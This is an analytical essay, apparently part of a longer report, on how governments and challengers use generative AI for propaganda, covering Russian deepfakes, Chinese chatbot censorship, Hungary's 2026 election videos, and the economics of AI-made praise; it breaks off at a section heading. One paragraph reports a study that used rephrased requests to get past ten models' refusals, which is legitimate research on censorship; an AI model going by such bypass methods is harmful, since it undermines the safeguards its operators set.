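Russia's best-known AI picture of Putin was aimed at foreigners. In September 2026 its embassy in South Africa shared an image of him taking a selfie with other leaders at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Summers, in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, notes that it includes two leaders who weren't there. It also carries an invisible watermark that identifies it as AI-made. 24 Канал's *Вірусні селфі Путіна та лідерів БРІКС виявилися підробкою штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing France 24, reports that several Russian diplomatic accounts spread such selfies, which were made with OpenAI's software and drew millions of views. According to NDTV, Russia's embassy in Kenya has also posted an AI video of Putin as Santa Claus, giving Narendra Modi a fighter jet and Volodymyr Zelensky handcuffs.

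A video from the same month was clearly aimed at Russians. Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes"), a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, showed a six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and the monster from *Alien* stuffing a ballot box. Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026) reports that a voice-over warned that footage of election violations might be AI-generated. The clip is obviously fake, and its purpose seems to be to make viewers doubt genuine footage, which protects the incumbent without mentioning him. Trump used the same tactic on pictures of missile fragments in Iran, but only after the pictures existed.

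The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Russian military units have used AI videos to fake the capture of towns they don't hold. УНН's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026), which summarises the same report, says commanders probably pass such videos up to Putin. If they do, he is being deceived by the kind of flattering fakes that help other rulers, and he may be making decisions about the war based on them.

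### Why these governments fear chatbots

Censors can read a newspaper before it goes to press and delete a post after it appears. They can't review a chatbot's answers this way, because it writes a new one for every user and nobody else sees it. China instead tests models with 2,000 questions, and a model can pass while getting one in ten wrong.

In April 2023 the Russian lawmaker Sergey Mironov complained that Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, made dystopian pictures when he asked for scenes with the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion of Ukraine. Beyer's *An Ambivalent Alliance* reports that users later noticed the prompt "Z Patriot" kept returning the same few muscular men, and "Russian patriots" produced cheering crowds with flags. Image generators normally make a new picture each time, so the developers had probably substituted fixed ones. Beyer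 suspects the developers gave in to state pressure, though they hadn't commented on the complaints.

Censoring a model's answers hides what it has learned without removing it. CEIAS cites work by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that the answers left out or rewrote. Rephrasing a request may bring some of them back. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used rephrased requests to try to get past the refusals of ten models, and found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to get past.

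The paper's main experiment used sets of requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or invented country. They also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with criticism, even when the planned event supported the government. This fits an old finding about Chinese censorship, that officials tolerate a good deal of complaint but little organising they don't control. The experiment can't establish whether the companies built this pattern in on purpose or the models learned it from censored text.

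## Does generative AI help those in power more than their challengers?

China's rulers don't face rivals in elections, but most of the other governments in these cases do, and their rivals can use the same software. There are two opposing arguments about who gains more from it.

One argument is that generative AI helps challengers more because it makes campaign films nearly free. These films used to need actors, a crew and an editor, which a government could afford but a new party or an exiled dissident often couldn't. Now one person with a laptop can make a passable film, and when costs fall this far, the people who gain most are usually those who couldn't afford to make one before.

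The second argument is that getting people to see a film has always been harder than making it. Incumbents have the ministries' social media accounts, usually a friendly state broadcaster and often a large advertising budget, so the same film reaches more people than it would for a challenger. They also have police and prosecutors, who can make it dangerous to share challengers' films. *Manufacturing Deceit* (2024), from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, suggested that it might be too early to tell whether AI was giving authoritarian powers a decisive advantage.

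Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is the best test since then. The government used AI far more than its opponents, with far more money behind it, but lost badly.

### Fidesz's videos

Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010, and his party, Fidesz, won four elections in a row. In 2024 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, broke with the party and built up a rival party, Tisza, which won 30% of the vote in that year's European election.

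Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, traced the main AI videos of the campaign that followed and recorded how often people played them on Facebook. Most of the videos came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM, its Hungarian initials).

| What the video shows | Who ran it | Date | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon about Tisza's supposed plans | NEM | October 2025 | 28 million |
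| A "Tisza Santa Claus" who brings a family harmful gifts | NEM | December 2025 | 17 million |
| Magyar and a former army chief forcing a young man into the army | NEM | October 2025 | 10 million |
| Volodymyr Zelensky watching people who downloaded Tisza's app | NEM | November 2025 | 10 million |
| Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, telling Magyar where to drive | The government's page and NEM | November 2025 | 9.2 million |
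| Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | NEM | October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| Von der Leyen phoning Magyar with orders | NEM | February 2026 | 3.7 million |
| The same phone call | Orbán's page | February 2026 | 1.8 million |
| A girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute | Two Fidesz pages | February 2026 | 1.5 million |

Facebook's advertising records show that the Santa Claus video reached at least 1.9 million different users. Its 17 million plays can include several by the same person, and Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters.

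There is unusually good evidence that NEM is a proxy for Fidesz. One of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, was a candidate on Fidesz's party list, according to *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), an EDMO briefing based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. An AFP report in The Sun Malaysia found that NEM had spent over 1.5 million euros on Facebook and YouTube promotions since 15 June 2025, more than any other political organisation in the European Union. Some of its videos showed people who don't exist complaining about Magyar's supposed policies.

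Advertising money explains much of the difference in plays in the table. Orbán's page and NEM posted the same phone call, and NEM's copy, which it paid to advertise, got twice as many plays as the prime minister's. Fidesz's execution film, its most shocking, got fewer plays on the party's two pages than any of the NEM videos listed. A challenger with the same software and no advertising budget would probably not have matched the plays of the execution film, let alone those of the cartoon.

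Fidesz and its allies had relied on paid online advertising for years. In the first nine months of 2025 they spent 9.2 million euros on political ads on Google and Meta, which owns Facebook. That was 87% of all such spending in Hungary, according to Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, in its study of why the campaign failed. Then both companies stopped accepting political ads in the EU, Meta from 6 October.

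All the NEM videos in the table came out after that date, and they got through because Meta's filters often missed them. Meta classified the Santa Claus advertisements as political only after they had finished running. Leaving out recognisable politicians seems to have helped, and AI makes it easy to tell a political story without them. In one NEM cartoon, a fox warns the animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a property tax.

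The most specific thing AI did for Hungary's incumbent was probably to help him get round an advertising ban, but this replaced only part of the advertising he had lost. EDMO reports that NEM spent at least 62,000 euros on political advertisements in the first month of Meta's ban. If NEM spent most of the 1.5 million euros before the ban, it had been spending roughly 400,000 a month. Political Capital concludes that the loopholes didn't make up for the lost advertising and that the contest online became much more even.

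The same tactic also worked on a small scale. Two Facebook pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 advertisements for AI war videos in a single constituency, where the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was the Fidesz candidate. Four of the videos got between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a district with about 76,000 voters. The pages' owners are unknown, though Fidesz seems the most likely to have paid for the ads.

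While Hungary's government was holding a postal vote on Ukraine's EU membership, state television also broadcast an AI video of Hungarian soldiers coming home from Ukraine in coffins. The challengers had no broadcaster of their own and no power to hold a national vote.

### The invented party programme

In November 2025, Index, a pro-government news site, published a document of about 600 pages that it said was Tisza's economic programme. The document supposedly planned tax rises worth 9 billion euros a year. Tisza immediately called it a fabrication. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes the programme as AI-written and mentions one of its absurd promises, an extra tax on pets.

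A Budapest court ruled that the document had nothing to do with Tisza. Magyar said the court also found that some of the document's references were AI "hallucinations", sources that don't exist, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*. Index appealed and published a correction after the ruling became final, but by then the election was over. Daily News Hungary reports that Index had to pay 500,000 forints (about 1,370 euros) in legal costs, and that Magyar complained the correction was in small print at the bottom of the page.

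Bors, a pro-government tabloid, printed a special edition about Tisza's alleged taxes, to be delivered free to more than four million households. A court ordered an immediate halt because the publisher should have known that the information was misleading. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over Tisza Party misinformation*, Bors carried on, arguing that the delivery company hadn't received a formal ban.

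The government also ran a "national consultation", a public survey that asked citizens what they thought of the alleged taxes. Magyar said it spread the forged document's claims at a cost of billions of forints. But the 600-page document can't have prompted the consultation, since Telex's *Orbán announces national consultation on Tisza’s supposed “leaked tax plans”* (2025) dates from September, two months before Index published the document. Index had also attributed an earlier forged tax proposal to Tisza, and a court later ordered a correction of that story too.

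This episode is the strongest support for the view that incumbents gain more. AI only made it easy to write a very long document, and the document's flaws may have helped the court. The rest depended on what Fidesz's side already had: a news site willing to publish the document, a tabloid willing to ignore a judge, and the state's own survey. A challenger could have generated 600 fake pages about Fidesz's plans just as easily, but couldn't have delivered them to every home in the country.

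### Which items carried a label

The government held that AI content is acceptable when properly labeled, but its practice varied. Orbán captioned the phone call "For now, this is only the work of artificial intelligence" and added that it could come true if voters made a bad decision on 12 April, as quoted in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*.

Observers disagree about whether the two best-known videos were labelled as AI-generated. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the international observers who monitored the vote, says the posts marked both the phone call and the execution as AI-generated. EDMO describes the videos as unlabelled but easy to recognise as AI. Both may be right if the label was in the text of the post but not in the video.

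Other items were meant to pass as real, or at least could have. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign director, posted a realistic video of Magyar talking about pension cuts in words he never spoke. It got 500,000 views, and Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. Fidesz's parliamentary group posted footage of a real campaign stop, altered with AI so that Magyar appeared to smash a cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán. Months earlier, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), the government's own AI commissioner, László Palkovics, had said that the technology had no place in a campaign.

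Magyar wasn't entirely consistent either. He told AFP that clearly visible AI was acceptable and that anything else could amount to election fraud, but he had posted an unlabelled AI picture of himself in combat uniform.

That picture is one of the few items in the Hungarian material that praises anyone. Nearly all of Fidesz's AI output attacked Magyar, Ukraine or Brussels, and it promoted Orbán only by implication, as the man who would keep the war away. The campaign had begun with the government's achievements and its handouts to voters, but Political Capital found that these messages faded because they didn't change how people saw public services. The closest thing to synthetic praise was a network of about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Journalists at Telex exposed the network, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social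 media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). Hungary is therefore better evidence on whether incumbents have an advantage with AI in general than on whether they can use it to make themselves look good.

### What the opposition did instead

Tisza made little use of AI. The exception in the opposition was the Democratic Coalition, a smaller party that wanted to end voting rights for Hungarians living abroad. Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the party, published six highly realistic AI videos in which fictional Hungarians abroad said they would vote for Orbán or Fidesz and then laughed. Each video got between 141,000 and 330,000 views. The Democratic Coalition won no seats, though few people had expected it to do well.

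Magyar relied on livestreams, long videos and replies to comments, and on touring the country. Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms, and Tisza got more engagement. In the last week of the campaign Magyar posted 61 times on Facebook to Orbán's 81 and received about 50% more reactions, comments and shares. Their 50 most popular posts from mid-January to mid-March show a similar gap, with 4.8 million interactions for Magyar and 2.8 million for Orbán. (Being the popular candidate also produces such numbers, so they don't prove that his style was the reason.)

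He also used leaks from inside Fidesz's communications team to warn voters about smears before they appeared. Psychologists call this "prebunking", and people who have already heard about a trick tend to resist it better. Political Capital thinks the warnings worked and may have discouraged parts of the pro-government media from making full use of an alleged sex video of two Tisza politicians. Prebunking is cheap and needs no AI, but the audience has to trust the person giving the warning.

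### What the defeat shows about AI

Turnout was almost 80%. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats with 53.2% of the vote, and Fidesz won 52 with 38.6%, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz's large lead in the volume of AI content was not enough to keep its unpopular government in power.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the videos had no effect or that they backfired. The evidence for backfiring is a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, in which 90% of respondents called AI-generated or manipulated video in politics entirely unacceptable. But people often disapprove of things that influence them. In the same survey, 73% said they had seen political videos they believed were AI-made or manipulated, and 37% said they had at some point believed a video and later learned that it was fake.

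The survey also found that 88% of Tisza supporters but only 53% of Fidesz supporters said they had come across such videos. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer, or they may have seen just as many but recognised fewer, since they rated their own ability to spot fakes lower.

Opinions about the war are better evidence, because most of the videos were about war. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, in surveys by Policy Solutions that Political Capital cites. Political Capital's own survey found that 62% of the public rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to drag Hungary into the war, while 78% of government supporters accepted it. This suggests that the campaign sustained the beliefs of people who already agreed with it and persuaded few others. Political Capital's own assessments are mixed. Its April paper takes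 Fidesz's 36% of the domestic list vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant effect, but a vote share can't separate the effect of AI videos from that of sixteen years in power.

Fidesz also appeared to be losing before almost all of these videos came out. By June 2025, more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz, and 53% thought Magyar would make a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. A government that is already losing has the most reason to try extreme material. If desperate governments use the most AI, heavy use and defeat will often occur together, even if the videos win a few votes.

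The defeat also had ordinary causes. Prices had risen, hospitals and schools were in poor shape, and people were angry about corruption. The AI campaign failed to draw attention away from these problems.

### Six countries, 93 interviews

*Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compares Hungary with Bolivia, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, all countries where democracy has weakened. It draws on 93 long interviews about how political elites take up generative AI, and sorts the answers into themes.

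The researchers' main finding is that local political, economic and social conditions shaped the adoption of AI more than its capabilities did. Elites fitted AI into their existing kinds of propaganda, which included bots, voice clones and "cheapfakes" (fakes made with ordinary editing). The researchers argue that this consolidates elite power and brings the digital methods of authoritarian states into countries that are still partly democratic.

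In Hungary, NEM used AI to dramatize a false claim created with an older technique, selective video editing. In October 2025, Fidesz's youth wing published a clip of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, the former army chief who had joined Tisza, apparently calling for compulsory military service. The clip was a cheapfake, made by cutting the start of his sentence, in which he said the situation did not require it. NEM then put the same clip into an AI video of Ruszin-Szendi and Magyar breaking into a couple's home to conscript the man.

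In earlier research for *Buying State Power*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley interviewed 60 media and political experts in Bolivia, Hungary, Tunisia and Turkey. They found that elites and their allies used advertising money, in both old and new media, to spread pro-government propaganda and attack critics. This fits the Hungarian figures well. A ruling party that already knows how to buy attention can promote cheap AI-generated videos as soon as the software is available.

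The claim about consolidating power is harder to support with interviews, which can show why politicians adopt a tool and how they use it but can't measure how much power it brings them. "Elites" is also a wider group than incumbents, since it can include rich opposition politicians. And one of the six ruling parties has since lost an election after using AI more heavily than any other government in the EU. The loss doesn't refute the study, because AI can strengthen a ruler without making him unbeatable, but it does rule out the stronger claim that AI guarantees a ruler's victory.

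### Candidates in prison, in exile or in hiding

The best evidence that generative AI helps challengers comes from places where they can't safely appear in public. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison during the February 2024 election. His party used an AI clone of his voice to campaign and to deliver a victory speech, but the party didn't take power.

For the Belarusian parliamentary election of February 2024, the team of exiled opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya presented a chatbot named Yas Gaspadar as a candidate. Running openly against Alexander Lukashenko can mean prison. CEPA, an American policy institute, points out that the state can't identify or jail an invented man and that engineers anywhere in the world can run his campaign.

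Gaspadar worked mainly as a publicity stunt. He couldn't win a seat, but he drew attention to a fraudulent election because foreign journalists were curious about AI. That curiosity won't last, so a second virtual candidate would get less coverage.

Venezuelan journalists have found a more lasting use for generative AI. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, when the authorities were arresting reporters, a group of independent outlets began presenting their news through two AI newsreaders so that no journalist had to show their face. The journalists were open about using AI to avoid arrest, unlike Venezuela's state-backed stations, which had hidden who was behind their invented newsreaders.

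In all three cases, AI replaced a person whom the government could punish. None of the three depended on deceiving the audience, so labeling the content as AI-generated would not have made it less effective. But the Hungarian government's realistic fakes of Magyar lost much of their value once viewers knew they were not real.

Opposition parties in freer countries also use AI for ordinary attacks. In Germany's 2025 election, the notable user was Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right opposition party. Demény and colleagues count more than 730,000 views for one video shared by its co-leader, Alice Weidel. Being in government therefore does not explain why parties use these tools.

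### When each argument holds

The argument that cheap tools favour challengers is strongest when the government can keep a challenger from appearing in public but can't keep recordings from reaching people. Khan had a large following that was eager to share his speeches. A dissident with no following gains much less, because AI can help him make a film but not find an audience. Even a popular challenger can lose his audience if the government blocks the platforms or arrests people for sharing.

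Generative AI helps incumbents most when the ruling party controls how material reaches people and nobody can answer it in time. Hungary met the first condition but only part of the second. The courts were too slow to stop the invented programme, but ODIHR found that candidates could campaign freely, and independent news sites had large audiences online. Without free campaigning and independent news, the same videos might have done better. The government would also have needed them less, because a ruler who can jail his rival doesn't have to discredit him with animated videos.

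AI may therefore matter most in elections that are unfair but still competitive. In these elections, incumbents can pay to reach more people and use the state's channels, so they get more out of each video than challengers do. But they can still lose if voters see a credible alternative.

Generative AI probably gives incumbents a smaller advantage when they praise themselves than when they attack rivals. Voters can compare a boast about hospitals with the hospital they use, which may be why Fidesz's messages about its record faded. Viewers similarly compared Cameroon's AI video of Paul Biya's achievements with the president they hadn't seen in months. Attacks are harder to test because voters can't check before the election what a rival would do in office.

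## What does generative AI change about the cost of a personality cult?

Hungarian voters could compare Fidesz's boasts with the hospitals they used. A personality cult is less vulnerable to that kind of check, because it can work even if nobody believes the praise, as long as people repeat it. Rulers have always had to spend the most on getting people to repeat it.

The costs of a personality cult come from producing praise, spreading it, and getting people to take part. Generative AI has made praise almost free to produce, but it reduces the cost of spreading it by less. It can't get people to attend a parade, although it can generate a video of one.

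### Making the praise

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives the most detailed public estimate of what written propaganda costs. It estimates the cost of a social media post written by a person, using job advertisements and reporters' accounts of Russian "troll farms", offices whose staff post under false names. Staff earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

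Musser estimated that generating the same post cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 at 2023 prices. Prices have dropped since. In August 2026, Google charged $2.50 per million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) written by one of its cheapest models. At that price, a post of 40 tokens, the length Musser assumed, costs a hundredth of a cent. Ten million posts cost $1,000, whereas writing them by hand would cost $4.4 million.

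Musser doubted that most propagandists would publish a model's output unread, so he also estimated the cost of having a person check the model's drafts. The cost of a usable post is the cost of generating and checking one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are good enough. If a checker works five times as fast as a writer, checking a draft costs 9 cents. If generating a draft costs 1 cent and three in four are usable, each usable post costs about 13 cents, 70% less than one written by hand. Over ten million posts, that saves roughly $3 million, which matches the result of Musser's simulation. On average, the model paid for itself once a quarter of its drafts were usable.

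Today's lower prices barely change that result. Even if generation were free, the checked post would still cost about 12 cents, because nearly all the money goes to the checker. A propagandist can save the rest only by doing without the checker. The pro-Kagame network in Rwanda seems to have done that at least some of the time, since some of its users mistakenly posted the instructions they had given ChatGPT.

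The saving matters little to a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's data releases that, by the end of 2021, accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million messages, those linked to Saudi Arabia about the same number, and those linked to Turkey 15 million. At 44 cents each, 17 million posts cost $7.5 million, which a state can easily afford. Some posts cost far less, because many of the Saudi and Egyptian accounts automatically posted verses of the Quran. States could already post at this volume before AI. AI made it cheap to vary the wording and let people without a state's budget post as much. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small organisations and even individuals can now produce strong propaganda on ordinary computers.

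AI companies can raise the cost of propaganda again by closing propagandists' accounts, but not by much. Musser calculated that if a freely downloadable model is 90% as good as the company's, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the propagandist would switch to the free model.

Video became cheap later than text. Google's main video model cost 75 cents per second with sound until September 2025, when the company cut the price to 40 cents, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025). gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) reports that the new, cheaper model came out in November 2026 at 7 cents per second. The same month, the Chinese company Sand.ai began selling sharper 30-second clips with sound for half a yuan per second, also about 7 cents. Its model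 ranked first in the world on a widely used leaderboard, according to 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026). Another Chinese model launched in October at as little as 0.09 yuan, a little over one cent, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. At least one model that anyone can download now ranks in the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), so a propagandist with the right hardware needn't pay per second.

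Videos cost more to make than these list prices suggest, because most clips need several attempts. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), a price comparison by a company that sells access to these models, recommends multiplying the price by the number of attempts per usable clip. At 7 cents per second, a two-minute film like Paul Biya's campaign montage costs $8.40 if every shot works the first time and $84 if every shot takes ten attempts. Neither figure includes the wages of the person who writes the prompts and edits the result, which will usually come to more than the cost of generating the video.

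### What a propaganda site did with the savings

Musser's figures come from a model, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, measured a real operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles from hyperpartisan sites and from RT, changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September they started using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The researchers could date the switch because the site accidentally published parts of the instructions to the model.

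The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period. To avoid exaggerating the effect, the researchers excluded the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The 880 Americans who read articles about Ukraine from one period or the other found them about equally persuasive and the site about equally credible.

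DC Weekly's operators can't have saved much money on writers, because they had been copying articles, which costs almost nothing. AI let them steal a wider range of articles. They could now rewrite an ordinary news report, or one in Russian, to suit the site. The model also scored source articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose.

The study doesn't establish how much money was involved, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The site was also aimed at foreigners and mostly attacked Ukraine and American Democrats, so it is only indirect evidence about rulers who praise themselves at home. Still, output rose far less than the price of text fell, which suggests that the price of text wasn't what had been limiting the site's output.

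### Spreading it, and getting people to take part

Musser covered only the cost of writing, and he noted that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more. The Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll farm, fits that description. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts its output at almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of its 2016 campaign in the United States, from a team of 400. That is two and a half pieces per person per week, an amount Russian troll farms expected a writer to produce in half an hour. Either the count misses most of the work or the staff spent their time on other tasks, such as running the 470 pages, accounts and groups that carried the posts.

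According to the interviews by Daepp and colleagues, AI helped propagandists get past both human and automated detection, so they presumably lose fewer accounts. It also lets one team work in several languages. But it doesn't make advertising cheaper. The pro-Fidesz National Resistance Movement spent at least 62,000 euros on political advertisements in one month. Even if a euro were worth only a dollar, that would pay for over 240 hours of generated video at Google's price.

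Public participation is even harder to automate. Somebody has to hire the buses, give civil servants the day off, record who stayed away and punish them. AI makes none of this cheaper, unless the ruler replaces the real crowd with an AI-generated one.

In an invented example, a president wants a month of birthday celebrations with 100,000 admiring comments, ten two-minute films, online advertising and a rally of 25,000 people. The comments and generated films use the prices above, with ten attempts per shot and nobody checking the comments. The advertising is close to the Hungarian figure. The other numbers, $20,000 for a film with a real crew and $20 per person for transport and food at the rally, are assumptions.

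| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and an invented crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 comments | $44,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Ten films | $200,000 | $840 | $840 |
| Advertising | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| The crowd | $500,000 | $500,000 | $84 |
| Total | $804,000 | $560,850 | $60,934 |

Making the praise costs over 99% less, but the whole celebration costs only 30% less. The large saving comes when the president replaces the rally with one more film. Different assumed prices would change the percentages, but the pattern would reverse only if the rally were very cheap or the films very expensive.

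### Why the expense was useful

Much of the research on personality cults suggests that a cheaper cult is not better for the ruler, because the expense was part of how cults worked.

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Official media called him the country's father and a gallant knight, and few Syrians seem to have taken this literally. Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, argues that the cult made them act "as if" they believed it and wasn't meant to convince them. Citizens held up placards that together formed his face, signed oaths in blood and put his picture in their shop windows. Everyone who saw this learned that the regime could make people do it. More absurd performances made this clearer, since nobody would take part in them unprompted.

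Wedeen's *Acting “As If”* (1998) describes a visiting officer who ordered a group of Syrian soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. Another had seen him crush the sun and light the world with his own face. Then a soldier Wedeen calls M said he had dreamed that his mother was a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. He was beaten and discharged. Dreams praising the leader were easy to invent, and an AI model could write a thousand of them in a minute. They mattered because each soldier had to stand up and tell one in front of the others, knowing he would be punished if he refused.

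Jokes about the cult were common in Syria. Wedeen thinks that laughing together made people less isolated, because it showed them that others were pretending too, but that it also confirmed that everybody was obeying against their will. People could be as ironic as they liked, provided they still held up the placard. By contrast, an American who laughs at a picture of Donald Trump as a king and scrolls past it isn't obeying, because nobody required anything of him.

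In a survey experiment for *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Haifeng Huang showed people crude messages from a propaganda campaign then under way in China. The messages lowered their opinion of the regime, but also made the state look powerful and made people less willing to protest. On this account, crude propaganda makes people like the government somewhat less and fear it somewhat more.

Cheap AI propaganda could cost the government citizens' affection without making them fear it, if they think anyone with a laptop could have made a clumsy video. This is an inference, and it depends on what impressed Huang's respondents. AI would weaken the effect if they were impressed by the labour behind the messages, but it would hardly matter if they were impressed by the state's ability to put the same slogan on every wall and channel, which a dissident with the same software still can't do.

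### Flattery as proof of loyalty

Cults also pass information from officials to the ruler. A ruler who punishes critics has trouble finding out who really supports him, because everyone has a reason to lie. Scholars call this problem the dictator's dilemma. They call the lying preference falsification, which means saying in public what one doesn't believe in private, out of fear or for advantage. Praise can help with the dilemma if giving it harms the person who gives it. According to Inside Story, an official who humiliates himself in public damages his reputation with everyone else, which makes his praise credible to the ruler.

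Victor Shih, a political scientist, studied what he called "nauseating" displays of loyalty in China. In official newspapers from 2000 to 2004, he found that protégés of Jiang Zemin, then the outgoing leader, were more likely than others to parrot his signature doctrine. *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in Post-Deng China*, by contrast, covers provincial newspapers from 2005 to 2012 and finds that protégés of both Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao, were less likely to echo their patron's campaigns. Its explanation is that the campaigns had become a way to recruit new followers. Even before chatbots could write slogans, then, a ruler who counted them to identify his allies would have picked different people in the two periods.

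Xavier Marquez's idea of "flattery inflation" explains why such signals lose their value. In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), a post on his blog Abandoned Footnotes, he argues that if the rewards for praise are large enough, or the penalties for silence harsh enough, opportunists will praise as loudly as true believers. That form of praise then no longer distinguishes the two groups, and people who want to stand out have to go further. An earlier post describes how this happened to Soviet place names. In the 1930s, towns, universities and factories asked to be named after a member of the leadership, hoping for protection, money or, in one university's case, a dormitory. Eventually nearly every institution had a leader's name, so having one was no longer a distinction, but going without one had become almost impossible.

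*Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) turns the idea into a formal model. In the model, people find it psychologically hard to repeat barefaced lies. It is easier for loyal people, because the lies are close to what they think, and for unscrupulous people, because lying doesn't bother them. A dictator can use loyal people as propagandists and unscrupulous ones as enforcers, so watching who joins in the cult, and how eagerly, helps him fill posts.

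Marquez likes the model but doubts that it explains the great cults of the twentieth century. Stalin had watched his colleagues crush peasant revolts, so he didn't need flattery to learn which of them were ruthless. Marquez thinks the cult mainly made it harder for them to unite against him. The model also covers only elites in dictatorships, and it explains little about displays aimed at the public, such as the statues on which Turkmenistan's government spent millions. He thinks it may fit Trump's administration better, because extravagant praise of Trump damages a person's reputation outside the administration, but he calls this idle speculation.

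In all of these accounts of flattery, the flatterer sacrifices his reputation or his self-respect, and AI doesn't reduce that sacrifice. A minister who posts a chatbot's ode to the president under his own name is as ridiculous as one who wrote it himself. AI does weaken praise that was valued for the effort behind it. Soviet factories and committees sent Stalin gigantic rugs with his face on them, and somebody sent a portrait of him on a grain of rice. A generated portrait takes a few seconds and shows no such effort. Praise from anonymous accounts is the weakest evidence of loyalty, because nobody's reputation suffers for it.

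### When a display proves strength

The general rule comes from the theory of costly signals. A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone without the claimed strength or loyalty wouldn't pay for it. A display proves that a ruler is strong only if it costs a strong ruler less than he gains by being thought strong, and costs a weak ruler more than that:

cost to a strong ruler < benefit of looking strong < cost to a weak ruler

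Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular president can fill the square for the birthday rally at $20 a head, or $500,000 in total. An unpopular one has to pay or threaten everybody who comes, which costs $100 a head, or $2.5 million. Being thought strong is worth $1 million to either of them, because it keeps opponents at home and generals loyal. The popular president gains $500,000 by holding the rally, but the unpopular one would lose $1.5 million, so he doesn't hold it. Anyone who sees a full square can therefore conclude that the president is popular.

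Now either president can buy a film of a full square for $84. Both costs are far below $1 million, so the right-hand half of the condition fails and both presidents release a film. Citizens who thought their president had a one in two chance of being popular should still think so after watching it. The popular president loses something too, because footage of his real rally now looks like everyone else's.

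This assumes that nobody can expose the fake. Suppose that exposure would cost the unpopular president $3 million in ridicule and defections. The film is then worth making only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%, since a 75% chance of gaining $1 million equals a 25% chance of losing $3 million. If he controls the press so tightly that exposure would cost him only $100,000, the film is worth making until the chance of getting caught reaches about 91%. Generating the crowd costs so little that only the risk of embarrassment deters him from faking it. So a picture of a crowd should be most believable where journalists are free to check it.

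The same rule applies to Syria as Wedeen describes it, but there the cost is the risk of public refusal. If a weak government ordered people to sign oaths in blood, they might refuse in public, which would be a disaster for it. A film of invented people signing oaths carries no such risk, so it can't show that the government would have survived giving real people that order.

Several different things could happen once the condition fails, and the cases so far bear on each of them unevenly.

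### More praise, worth less

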